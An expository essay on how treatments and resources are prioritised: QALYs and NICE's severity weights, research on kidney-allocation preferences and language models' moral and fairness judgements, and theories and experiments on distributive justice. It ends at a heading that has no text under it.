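Health economists in many countries measure how much good a treatment does in *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs), which combine length and quality of life into one number. A year in full health is worth 1 QALY, and a year in poorer health is worth less. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which recommends treatments for the National Health Service (NHS) in England, uses QALYs to weigh the benefits of new treatments against their costs.

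The calculation is simple:

QALYs = years of life × quality weight

The quality weight is 1 for full health and 0 for being dead, and it can be negative for states that people consider worse than death. In the earlier choice between 18 months with severe pain and 12 months with mild pain, weights of 0.5 and 0.8 give the longer treatment 9 quality-adjusted months and the shorter one 9.6, so the shorter one ranks first. If the weight for severe pain is 0.6 instead, the longer treatment gives 10.8 and ranks first. Health economists get these weights by asking people.

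### Trading years and taking risks

In the *time trade-off*, an interviewer describes a health state and asks someone to imagine living in it for ten years and then dying. The alternative is a shorter life in full health. The interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until the person finds the two equally good. If that happens at seven years, the state has a weight of 7/10, or 0.7.

The *standard gamble* uses risk instead of lost time. The person chooses between living in the state for certain and a treatment that restores full health with probability p but otherwise kills at once. Someone who is indifferent when p is 0.7 gives the state a weight of 0.7, because the expected value of the gamble is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0. The reasoning comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of preferences among gambles.

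The same person may answer the two questions differently. Someone who would give up three years out of ten, which implies a weight of 0.7, might accept no more than a 15% chance of immediate death, which implies 0.85. Neither answer is a mistake, but the standard gamble also reflects the person's attitude to risk. The time trade-off can be distorted too. A parent who wants to see a child through school may refuse to give up any of the ten years, however bad the pain. The method then gives life with that pain a weight of 1, the same as full health.

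Multiplying years by a fixed weight also assumes that people would give up the same proportion of their time for better health over any period. Someone who accepts 7 healthy years in place of 10 with a condition should accept 14 in place of 20. The formula doesn't fit a person who could bear the condition for 1 year but not for 20.

### Whose valuations count

In NICE's method, patients describe their health on a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. Members of the public, most of whom have never been in the health states they are judging, supply the weights for these answers.

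Patients often rate life with their condition more highly than the public does, a gap that Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson discussed in *Whose Quality of Life?* (2003). Healthy people may think only of what they would lose and overlook how well people adapt. But patients may also have lowered their expectations, in which case their high ratings understate the harm.

The choice of whose values to use affects what the NHS pays for. Suppose the public gives life with a certain disability a weight of 0.6, and people who have the disability give it a weight of 0.8. With the public's weight, a cure adds 0.4 QALYs a year, and a treatment that lets someone with the disability live ten years longer adds 6 QALYs. With the patients' weight, the cure adds 0.2 QALYs a year and the ten extra years add 8. Using the patients' values would strengthen their claim to life-saving treatment and weaken their claim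 to a cure.

Patients have better evidence than the public of what a condition is like. The case for using the public's values is mainly about who has the authority to decide, since taxpayers fund the NHS and any of them may come to need it. That argument doesn't apply when a doctor is helping one patient choose a treatment. In that case the patient's own values should count, or the best available prediction of them if the patient is unconscious.

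Changing the questionnaire can also change the weights. In 2026 NICE moved from a version of the EQ-5D with three severity levels for each kind of problem to one with five. The new version has 3,125 possible health states instead of 243, and a new set of public valuations. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warns that this could restrict access to medicines that improve life without extending it. Lamb writes for the drug industry's trade association, which has an interest in the matter, but the arithmetic is sound. If a new survey raises the weight of a state from 0.6 to 0.7, a drug that restores full health from that state gains 0.3 QALYs a year instead of 0.4, although it works as well as before.

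### Ten patients or one

Once the weights are fixed, QALYs rank every treatment, but they leave out who receives the benefit. A health service might be able to afford only one of two programmes. The first would give 1 QALY each to ten people with a mild illness, and the second would give 9 QALYs to one severely ill person. The totals are 10 and 9, so the first programme ranks higher.

Many people would choose the severely ill patient, because that person has much more to lose. A health service can build this view into the calculation by multiplying that patient's gain by a *severity weight*. With a weight of 1.2, the 9 QALYs count as 10.8 and the ranking reverses.

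Any weight above 10/9, or about 1.11, would do the same. But if the treatment gave the severely ill patient only 8 QALYs, the weight would have to exceed 1.25 for that patient to come first, and at 1.2 the ten people with the mild illness would come first again. So people who agree that severity matters still have to decide how much weight to give it.

### The weights NICE uses

NICE introduced severity weights of 1.2 and 1.7 in 2022, and *From Health Technology Assessment to Clinical Guidelines*, a 2026 abstract by NICE staff, describes both as still in use. They depend on how much health a patient loses under current care. NICE DSU (2024), a unit that gives NICE technical support, defines two measures of the loss. The *absolute shortfall* is the number of QALYs that patients lose compared with other people of the same age and sex. The *proportional shortfall* is the share of their expected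 QALYs that they lose. OHE, the Office of Health Economics, sets out the cut-offs:

| Weight | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.85 | below 12 QALYs |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 QALYs |
| 1.7 | at least 0.95 | at least 18 QALYs |

If the two measures give different weights, the higher one applies. The severely ill patient in the example would qualify for a weight of 1.2 if the illness left them with only 6 of the 20 QALYs expected at their age, an absolute shortfall of 14 and a proportional shortfall of 0.7. An 80-year-old who could have expected 5 QALYs and will get 0.2 loses only 4.8, but that is 96% of the total, so the weight is 1.7. Someone who thinks the number of lost years matters most could reasonably object that the weights are the wrong way round.

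The weight also jumps at the boundaries between categories. A patient with an absolute shortfall of 17.9 gets a weight of 1.2 and one with a shortfall of 18 gets 1.7, though no doctor could tell from examining them which was more severely ill.

A weight raises the price that NICE will accept. A committee that would normally pay £30,000 for a QALY could pay £51,000 at a weight of 1.7. NICE justifies severity weights with evidence that people in the UK place a high value on treating the most severe diseases, and with two public consultations that broadly supported the idea. But it set the size of the weights so that they would take no more from other patients than the modifier they replaced, which applied to drugs given near the end of life and went up to 1.7. NICE acknowledged that it needed more research on how much extra weight the public would give to severe diseases.

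OHE's *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales* found that the public gave priority to patients at a much lower level of severity than NICE does, and valued their health gains more at almost every level. The drug industry's trade association founded OHE, and drug companies would benefit from higher severity weights, so an independent replication would be useful. A public dialogue run by NICE led to a recommendation to explore factors other than the QALY shortfall, which suggests that even a better-chosen severity weight would leave something out.

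To match the public's preferences, the NHS would have to take money from other care. *NICE's new methods* cites estimates that, between 2009 and 2011, drugs approved under the old end-of-life modifier gave late-stage cancer patients about 12,401 QALYs a year, while other patients lost between 18,330 and 27,496. Even at the maximum weight of 1.7, the gain counts as only about 21,100 QALYs, which is between the two estimates of the loss, so someone who accepted that weight still couldn't be sure that the policy had done more good than harm.

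### Breaking ties between kidney patients

NICE makes decisions about groups of patients it will never meet, but when two people need the same kidney, someone has to choose between individuals.

Many patients have a friend or relative who would give them a kidney but isn't a match. A *kidney exchange* lets such pairs swap donors. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, and two other patients have type B and donors of type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not with both, so one of the type-B patients won't get a kidney. Either swap produces two transplants, so a program that only counts transplants ranks them equally.

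In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used public judgements to break such ties. They first asked 100 online workers to name facts about a patient that a kidney policy morally ought to consider, and facts it ought not to. Eighty thought age should count and ten thought it shouldn't, though the instructions had given age as an example. Fifty-three named health behaviour, such as diet and drug use, 44 named other aspects of health, and 18 named dependants.

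A new group of 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. The 30-year-old light drinker without cancer won 94% of comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer won 6.4%. Between patients of the same age, heavy drinking counted against a patient more than cancer did.

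The researchers scored each type of patient using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning pairwise choices into scores. The top type scored 1 and the next scored 0.24. These scores mean that people would choose the first over the second about 81% of the time, not that the first patient is four times as important to save.

Nobody in the survey had compared two patients of one type with three of another, so Freedman and colleagues did not let the scores reduce the number of transplants. Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the sets of swaps that reach that number, it chooses the one with the highest total score.

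In simulations of five years of exchanges, the program matched about 62% of patients with or without the scores. With the scores, it matched patients of the highest-scoring type nearly twice as often as those of the lowest-scoring type, and almost all of the change affected pairs with hard-to-match blood types. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order made little difference. The exact scores mattered less than the exact weights do for NICE, where weighting can rank a smaller total gain above a larger one.

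Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their scores in a real exchange. The online workers had no expert advice on questions such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission, and patients, donors and surgeons did not help set the weights.

### Twenty people explain their choices

The survey recorded which patients people chose but not why. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 American adults about how they would allocate kidneys.

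Half of them used thresholds or similar rules. One counted dependants only as "some" or "none", because the suffering would be enormous whether one child lost a parent or two did. Others thought waiting time became important only at around five years, since the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. A weighted sum can't reproduce either rule, because it gives the second child as much weight as the first and the second year of waiting as much as the fifth.

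People also used the same fact for different reasons. Some took heavy drinking as a sign that a patient might not look after the new kidney, while others held patients responsible for damaging their health. Both reasons favour the lighter drinker, so a record of choices would not show which one a person had used. But if the heavy drinker had since completed treatment, the first reason would be much weaker, while the second might not be.

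In one case, participants chose between a patient with a dependant, who would gain ten years of life, and a patient with no dependants, who would gain 20 years. Twelve of the 20 participants chose the patient with the dependant. One interviewee hesitated, then chose the patient who would gain more years. Another thought the pros and cons cancelled out and chose whoever had waited longer. A third reasoned that ten more years could mean leaving behind a young adult rather than a child, but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

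Four people changed their minds during the interview. One had said the hours a patient could work after a transplant shouldn't matter, but later used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six said they were unsure of their judgements, and some of them said more information about the patients might change their answers.

Thirteen people thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. One liked the idea of a computer doing "the cold math" so that nobody had to feel guilty. Another found it frightening that a system might not see the value of a person's life.

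The twenty interviews show that a formula could predict a person's choices for a while without accounting for the person's reasons, and then fail when a new fact bears on those reasons. Twenty interviews are too few to establish how common any of these views are.

### The same case, asked again

The people who changed their minds in the interviews may have done so because someone asked them to explain themselves. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured how often answers change without such prompting by giving two small groups the same kidney cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On contested cases, people departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time on average. On the easy cases in the second group's survey, they did so no more than 1% of the time. That survey asked people to confirm each choice, and they reversed their choice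 at that step in fewer than 2% of the repeated cases, so misclicks are unlikely to explain the difference.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a much larger study, in which 404 people completed three to five sessions. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, described by eight features such as years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time. On average, people changed their answers to the same pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Of the 1,410 people who began the study, these 404 had stayed for at least three sessions and passed the attention checks, so a less committed group might have been even less consistent.

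Answers changed more often when a pair involved more trade-offs, and people who took longer to decide were somewhat less consistent. We would expect this of people torn between competing values, but simple noise could produce much the same pattern. If someone had a fixed score for every patient but made a small random error in each judgement, the error would rarely change their answer in an easy case but would often change it in a close one, even though their values never conflicted or changed.

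The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. For many of the more consistent participants, the model relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. These people may have grown tired and started to skip details, in which case their earlier answers are a better guide to what they value. Or they may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case the later answers are the better guide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it is hard to tell from choices alone which explanation is right for a given person, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

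Inconsistency also makes people's choices harder to predict. When the researchers trained a separate model on each person's choices, the average error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one.

### Language models and the coin toss

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues gave cases from several of these human studies to nine language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced these models, so the results may not describe current systems.

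The models generally chose the same patient as most people when one was clearly the stronger candidate, but diverged when considerations conflicted. With Freedman's eight types of patient, people tended to put age before drinking, but they still favoured a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank over a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek always chose the younger patient, like the doctor who always chooses longer survival and considers pain only to break ties. Several other models put drinking first. When nothing else differed, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose patients with fewer dependants, while most people chose those with more.

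The models' answers also varied less than people's. Across 14 cases, about 17% of people's answers differed from the most common one, while the figure for the models ranged from 0.2% to 6%. The comparison is slightly unfair because it sets many people against one model asked 60 times, and a single person's answers would also vary less than a group's. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would use a single system repeatedly, so it matters whether that system's answers reflect the range of human views.

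The researchers then let people and models flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. People took this option in cases of every kind, but the models hardly ever did. Giving the models other ways to avoid choosing, such as saying that both patients deserved the kidney or that more information was needed, made little difference.

People may choose to toss a coin between two patients for different reasons. They may think the patients have equal claims, or that the two are on a par in Chang's sense. They may slightly prefer one patient but feel that the preference is too weak to decide who lives. Or they may not want the responsibility. If a model always names a patient, the doctor who reads its answer can't see any of this.

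Fine-tuning improved models' predictions of which patient people would pick more than their predictions of when people would flip a coin. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 30 choices from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more choices from each. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77% when people had to pick a patient, and from 45% to 66% when they could also flip a coin. A simple decision tree did about as well. The fine-tuned models started to choose the coin, but in over 60% of those cases the person had picked a patient, and the models missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had wanted to flip it. Part of the problem is that the prompts described the patients but not the person choosing, so a model couldn't anticipate that two people would respond differently to the same case.

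### When doctors grade AI answers

Most participants in the kidney studies were members of the public. Doctors might agree with each other more, at least when they judge medical advice against a stated criterion. HealthBench, which OpenAI built to test medical AI, includes many such judgements. Doctors read a conversation and an AI response, then marked whether the response met one criterion from a rubric.

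*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, made by 186 doctors on 29,511 cases. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Because 77% of all verdicts were "met", chance alone would have produced disagreement on about 35%. Nearly every case had exactly two graders, so the figures imply a kappa of a little under 0.4.

To see where the variation came from, Borgohain and Mariathas used a model much like the one for book ratings on Goodreads. Differences between doctors accounted for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was unexplained.

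Like the reader effect on Goodreads, the 2.4% measures only differences in leniency. Two doctors could pass the same number of responses and still disagree about which ones deserve to pass, so the low figure doesn't show that the choice of doctor hardly matters. Disagreement makes up only part of the unexplained 81.8%. Even if the doctors agreed on every case, some responses would meet a criterion and others would fail it, and the model would leave that variation unexplained too.

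Borgohain and Mariathas found little that predicted when the doctors grading the cases would disagree. Medical specialty made almost no difference, and a program that used the full text of each case did no better than chance. The best predictor was a set of labels that doctors had separately given to some of the conversations. The graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the user had left out relevant information or asked an ambiguous question. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was in medical knowledge, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty.

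Missing information raised the odds of disagreement by a factor of about two and a half, so writing fuller test cases should reduce disagreement. The improvement might be modest, since the labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Much of the rest could be noise, but the amount is unknown because no doctor graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who saw the same slide again repeated a diagnosis of atypia, a borderline abnormality, only 53% of the time.

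These results are weaker evidence about value conflict than they seem, because none of the labels measured it. Doctors can agree that the evidence for a drug is unclear and that a good response should state this, so uncertainty in medical knowledge need not make them disagree. A panel of doctors had also agreed on the criteria before grading began, which settled some disputes about what a good answer should contain.

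Missing information can also expose a difference in values between graders. Disagreement was highest on criteria about asking for more context (30.0%), followed by emergency referrals (25.8%). Suppose someone reports chest pain without giving their age or saying how it started, and the AI advises them to see their own doctor within two days. One grader fails the response because the patient might be having a heart attack. Another passes it because most chest pain is harmless and sending everyone to hospital would delay care for people who need it more. If both then learn that the patient is 22 and strained a muscle at the gym, they will probably agree. But they still weigh a missed emergency against an unnecessary hospital visit differently, so they may disagree again when another patient leaves something out.

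## Distributive justice

NICE gives more weight to a health gain when it goes to someone severely ill. Governments face a similar decision when they set taxes and benefits, because they have to weigh income gains to poor people against gains to everyone else. Philosophers and economists have proposed rules for weighing these gains that are precise enough for a computer to apply, but the rules conflict.

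### Three people and four rules

Suppose three people can live under one of three distributions. A gives them 10, 10 and 1, B gives them 6, 6 and 5, and C gives them 9, 6 and 4. For now, assume the numbers measure each person's well-being on a common scale.

Utilitarians choose the distribution with the largest sum of well-being. Rawls's *difference principle*, also called *maximin*, makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. A mixed rule guarantees everyone a minimum, or floor, and then maximizes the sum. *Prioritarianism*, which Derek Parfit set out in *Equality or Priority?* (1995), adds up everyone's well-being but gives more weight to gains for people who have less. For example, if the rule adds the square roots of each person's well-being, raising one person from 1 to 4 adds as much to the total as raising another from 9 to 16.

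| Rule | A (10, 10, 1) | B (6, 6, 5) | C (9, 6, 4) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 21 | 17 | 19 | A |
| Best worst-off position | 1 | 5 | 4 | B |
| Largest sum with a floor of 4 | ruled out | 17 | 19 | C |
| Largest sum of square roots | 7.3 | 7.1 | 7.4 | C |

The last two rules agree on C only at these settings. A floor of 5 would pick B, and a floor of 1 would pick A. Replacing the square root, which is a power of 0.5, with a power of 0.7 would give the worse off less priority and pick A. A much stronger priority, such as adding up −1/x² for each person, would pick B. Someone has to choose the setting, just as someone had to choose the weight of pain against survival. The floor rule also doesn't rank two distributions that both leave somebody below the floor.

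The choice also depends on what the numbers measure. If they are incomes, and a person's well-being is the square root of their income, then a utilitarian will add square roots too and choose C. A utilitarian and a prioritarian could use the same formula for different reasons. The utilitarian thinks extra money does more good for poorer people, whereas the prioritarian thinks a given gain in well-being matters more when it goes to someone worse off.

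Under some theories, three numbers aren't enough to judge whether a distribution is just. Rawls's principles, which *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes in full, also require equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, so B would be unjust if only men could compete for the better positions. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that justice depends on how people got what they have. On that view, A is just if the first two people earned their shares through free exchange and unjust if they stole them.

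### Harsanyi and Rawls

Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both tried to derive the right rule from an impartial choice. People who know their own position are tempted to favour it, so Rawls and Harsanyi asked what people would choose without knowing theirs. Rawls called this restriction a *veil of ignorance*.

In papers from 1953 and 1955, Harsanyi imagined someone with an equal chance of turning out to be any member of society, with that person's tastes as well as their income. A rational person who faces known odds maximises expected utility, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. With n people, each chance is 1/n, so

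expected utility = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n

This is the average utility of the society. If the numbers in the example are utilities, A averages 7, C averages 6.3 and B averages 5.7, so Harsanyi's chooser picks A.

Rawls differs from Harsanyi in rejecting the premise that people behind the veil of ignorance have an equal chance of being anyone. In Rawls's version, they don't know the odds of ending up in any position, and he thought they had no good reason to treat all positions as equally likely when so much depended on the choice. Without probabilities, they can't calculate an average outcome for each rule. Rawls argued that they would therefore choose the rule with the best worst-case outcome (maximin), especially if it guaranteed them a decent life and the alternatives might not.

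Rejecting that premise is not enough to justify maximin, since there are other ways to choose without probabilities. Harsanyi also thought maximin was irrational as a general rule. In a 1975 reply to Rawls, he described someone in New York with a dull, badly paid job who gets a much better offer in Chicago. Taking it means flying, and the plane might crash, so anyone who considered only the worst outcome would stay in New York. Rawls, however, had defended maximin only for the special circumstances of the choice behind the veil of ignorance.

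Harsanyi's method already allows for caution, because a cautious person's utility rises more slowly as income grows. Greater caution alone therefore does not explain how Rawls's people differ from Harsanyi's. If the numbers in the example are incomes and utility is −1/x², equal chances of each income lead to B, which maximin also selects. *Biases in choices about fairness* cites proofs that more aversion to risk implies more aversion to inequality, and the reverse. It adds that the mathematics reveals little about psychology. Someone might accept a gamble with their own income but be unwilling to impose the same gamble on others.

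In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) quote R. M. Hare, who thought Rawls's arguments supported something less than maximin, the principle of making the lowest income as high as possible however much others lose. People insure their houses because a fire would ruin them, and for the same reason they might want to rule out extreme poverty, but this doesn't require maximin. Frohlich and Oppenheimer also doubted that one philosopher could work out alone what a varied group of people would agree on, and they believed that experiments could help.

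### Groups that had to agree

Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested two of Rawls's predictions: that people behind a veil of ignorance would agree unanimously on a principle, and that they would choose the difference principle. The 1992 book pools their early experiments with later ones from the United States, Canada and Poland.

Students in groups of five read about four principles for distributing income: maximising the lowest income, maximising the average income, maximising the average while keeping every income above a floor, and maximising the average while limiting the gap between richest and poorest. After passing a test on them, each student worked through four practice problems, choosing a principle in each and then drawing a slip that assigned them to an income class. They received $1 for every $10,000 of income,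 and the slip also showed what they would have earned under the other principles.

The group then discussed which principle to adopt for a final, larger payment, and could add principles of its own. The students didn't know which income distributions were available or which class they would draw. If they agreed unanimously in a secret ballot, the experimenters used a distribution that fitted their principle; otherwise, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

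All 76 groups that could talk as long as they liked reached agreement. Seven Polish groups failed to agree, but the experimenters there had asked for a vote after five minutes and stopped at the first impasse. Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, about three quarters chose the highest average above a floor, ten chose the highest average alone, and only one chose the highest possible floor. The transcripts contain both concerns that a floor is meant to balance. One student wanted to be rich but did not want "the feeling that there are people hungry", while others worried that a high floor would leave people with no reason to work.

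The students agreed about the form of the rule, but not about the size of the floor. The average floor was between about $10,000 and $11,300 at the three North American sites and nearly $20,000 in Poland, and groups at the same site also differed. Two groups that had adopted the same principle could therefore have chosen different income distributions. In one practice problem, if the five income classes are equally large, a floor of $12,000 selects a distribution with an average income of $21,600, while a floor of $15,000 selects one with an average of $18,200.

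The result counts against Rawls's prediction more clearly than against Harsanyi's. Harsanyi wanted to maximise average utility, but the students could only choose to maximise average *income*. A student who thought the first few thousand dollars mattered most might have chosen a floor because it raised expected utility. The experiment isn't a perfect test of Rawls's prediction either. The students knew that a random draw would decide their income class, and the lowest class in that practice problem would have earned them less than $2. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tried to raise the stakes by giving some groups a $40 credit they could lose, but losing $40 is still far from the intolerable life that the people in Rawls's thought experiment want to avoid.

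### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,508 people for five online studies of a game in which four players harvest trees from fields of different density. An AI assistant could either help the players with the poorest fields or collect as many trees as possible by working in the richest ones. Some participants chose the assistant's principle behind a veil of ignorance, before they knew which field they would have, and others chose afterwards.

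In four of the studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose the principle that helped the worst off, with odds between 2.2 and 9.3 times those of people who knew their field. In the fifth, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", though charts still showed what each would do. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant in that study. The original description of one principle mentioned players who were "most disadvantaged", so the effect may depend partly on wording that invites people to think about fairness.

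The researchers also tested whether people would keep to their choice when it no longer suited them. After the game, each participant received a new field and chose again. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst off from behind the veil did so again, even though the other principle would now benefit them more. Only 30% of those who had first made the same choice knowing their position did so. Among participants who had first chosen the largest harvest, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the others chose it again when it no longer benefited them more.

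People behind the veil might have helped the worst off because they were afraid of getting a poor field. In the first study, however, attitudes to risk explained only 6.5% of the variation in their choices, while mentions of fairness in their explanations explained 51.2%. This comparison is biased towards fairness, because the researchers measured risk with a general questionnaire but asked people to explain this specific choice after making it. Someone who had chosen to help the worst off out of caution could still have described the choice as fair. In another of the studies, the researchers told participants that the other players were bots, and those behind the veil still favoured the worst off, even though no other people were affected.

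These results don't contradict the finding about floors, because Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles. Anyone who would have preferred a guaranteed minimum and then the largest harvest could choose only one half of that rule. The researchers suggest testing such mixed principles next, and they accept that this kind of evidence can't settle which principle is right.

### Needs and tastes

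Both sets of experiments described people by how much they had or could earn. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, found that people also consider why one person gains more from a good than another does.

Respondents in one survey divided 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith, who care only about getting vitamin F. Jones's body extracts 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and nothing from an avocado. Smith's extracts 50 milligrams from either. Of the 163 respondents, who chose from five divisions, 82% gave Jones eight grapefruit and Smith everything else, so that each got 800 milligrams. Only 2% gave Jones all the grapefruit, although that would have raised the total from 1,600 to 1,800 milligrams.

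For a second group, Smith extracted only 20 milligrams from each fruit. Again 82% chose the division that gave both men the same amount, which meant halving Jones's share to four grapefruit. But when Smith could extract only 9.1 milligrams, equality would have left Jones with two grapefruit, and just 38% of 52 people chose it. Maximin recommends the equal division in all three cases, so it matched most people's judgement until Jones had to give up too much.

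The researchers then changed the story but kept the numbers. Jones and Smith now wanted the fruit for its taste. Jones would pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and hated avocados, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. Of 122 people, 28% chose the equalising division, down from 82% in the earlier version, and 35% gave Jones all the grapefruit. When Smith would pay only 20 cents, 6% chose the equalising division and 47% gave Jones all the grapefruit. People were much more willing to compensate Smith for a poor metabolism than for weaker enthusiasm.

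A rule that takes only the two men's benefits as inputs must treat the vitamin case and the taste case alike, because the formulas are identical. Each rule in the table therefore leaves out something that mattered to most respondents. One could label each case "need" or "taste" and use a different rule for each, but Yaari and Bar-Hillel replied that real cases rarely come with such a label. They borrowed the example of a sculptor who requires very expensive materials. Whether this is a need, a taste or a matter of productivity is unclear, so someone would have to judge the case before applying any rule.

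### A redistribution rule trained on votes

When people produce something together, a just division may also depend on what each of them contributed. *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, by Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, uses an experiment to estimate how common three views on this are. Strict egalitarians divide the proceeds equally. Libertarians let people keep what their own contribution produced. Liberal egalitarians hold people responsible for their choices, but not for the luck that made their efforts more or less productive.

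In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tested a rule that an AI system learned from people against the same three views. In every round, one of four players received 10 coins and the others received between 2 and 10 each. All four could keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a referee shared it out.

Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins, and three poor players each put in both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6. A strict egalitarian referee pays everyone 4.4. A libertarian one pays the rich player 8 and the others 3.2 each. A liberal egalitarian one pays players in proportion to the share of their own coins they gave, so the rich player gets 2.5 and the others get 5.0 each. The rich player has then lost half of what they put in and may stop contributing, which would leave less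 for everyone.

The training went as follows:

1. The researchers collected games from about 4,000 people and trained neural networks to imitate how they contributed.
2. They gave these virtual players a simple way of voting. In pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was their total payout relative to their starting coins. If this was higher by 1 under one referee than under another, a virtual player voted for the first about 80% of the time.
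3. A second neural network, acting as referee, adjusted its payments by reinforcement learning to win as many virtual votes as possible.
4. New groups of people played under this referee and a rival, and then voted for the one they wanted to play under again. The researchers used their games to improve the virtual players and repeated the process.

The final rule was close to liberal egalitarianism, since it paid players according to the share of their coins they gave. But it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half of their coins. It won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian one and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. Under the most unequal starting conditions, it won 47.4% against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was not reliably different from a tie. It also won 62.4% of votes against human referees, who had trained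 for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote.

The researchers trained another referee on virtual players who only maximised their own earnings. It learned to pay mostly the three poorer players, who could outvote the rich one. When real people played, the rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. The referee trained on human play won 57.2% of votes against this one.

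Most of these players, having tried two rules, voted to play another game for money under the learned one, but this doesn't establish that the rule is just. The players knew their own positions, and the virtual votes that trained the referee depended entirely on each player's own payout. A preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), lists a separate question, asked after the vote, about which referee would be fairer, so the researchers did not treat the vote as a verdict on fairness. The 45.5% who preferred the liberal egalitarian rule may have had better reasons than the majority. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority over a minority, and they suggest adding protections to the objective like those that laws often include.

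Those protections would have to come from somewhere other than the votes. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) also describes the AI Economist, a tax-design system whose developers wrote the objective themselves. The objective is total income multiplied by a measure of equality based on the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and rises with inequality. If equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, the three distributions in the table score 15.0, 16.3 and 15.7, so B scores highest. Researchers who train on votes don't have to choose between productivity and equality in this way, but they still choose who votes, on what, and how large a majority is enough.

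### How language models judge a share

A language model can judge an allocation without any such training. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' judgements resemble people's by giving models questions that 150 people had answered in an earlier study. Each question cast the respondent as one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure, and stated what each item was worth to them. In one example, the respondent values the whole treasure at $236 and gets a trophy and a jacket worth $73.

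Theorists have several tests for such a division. It is *proportional* if each of the four pirates gets at least a quarter of the treasure's value by their own valuation, which is $59 for this respondent. It is *envy-free* if no pirate would prefer another's bundle. When items can't be split, sometimes no division passes these tests, so theorists also use weaker ones. For example, a division is *envy-free up to one good* if any pirate who envies another would stop if a single item were removed from the other's bundle.

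People and models ranked these standards in a similar order, but the models were stricter. About half the time, people accepted a share that met only a weaker standard. Most models accepted such a share much less often, and the most advanced ones almost never did. A model's answer matched the corresponding person's in 55% to 67% of cases. Part of the gap is unavoidable because people who saw the same question disagreed, but greater ability didn't close it. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model in the main comparison, matched people less often than the much smaller Phi-4.

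Some questions offered a swap and showed how it would affect the other pirate. When a swap would leave neither side worse off, people took it less than half the time, while every model took it in over 80% of cases. Many people also made swaps that helped someone else but left themselves worse off, which most models never did. A model negotiating for such a person might therefore refuse a division the person would have accepted, or withhold a concession they would have made.

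The wording of the question changed people's answers too. They accepted their share 73% of the time when asked whether it was acceptable, but kept it only 31% of the time when offered a swap. Han and colleagues count a refusal to swap as a judgement that the share is fair. This is doubtful, since someone can think their share is fair and still want a better one.

Training on the human answers didn't help much. Phi-4 improved on questions about acceptability mainly by repeating the most common answer, and another model's accuracy fell by more than 40% on the questions about swaps. Han and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of data and don't rule out that more would help. The people in their tests differ only in what they value, so the study can't show whether models distinguish a need from a taste, as Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents did.

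### Are popular judgements evidence about justice?

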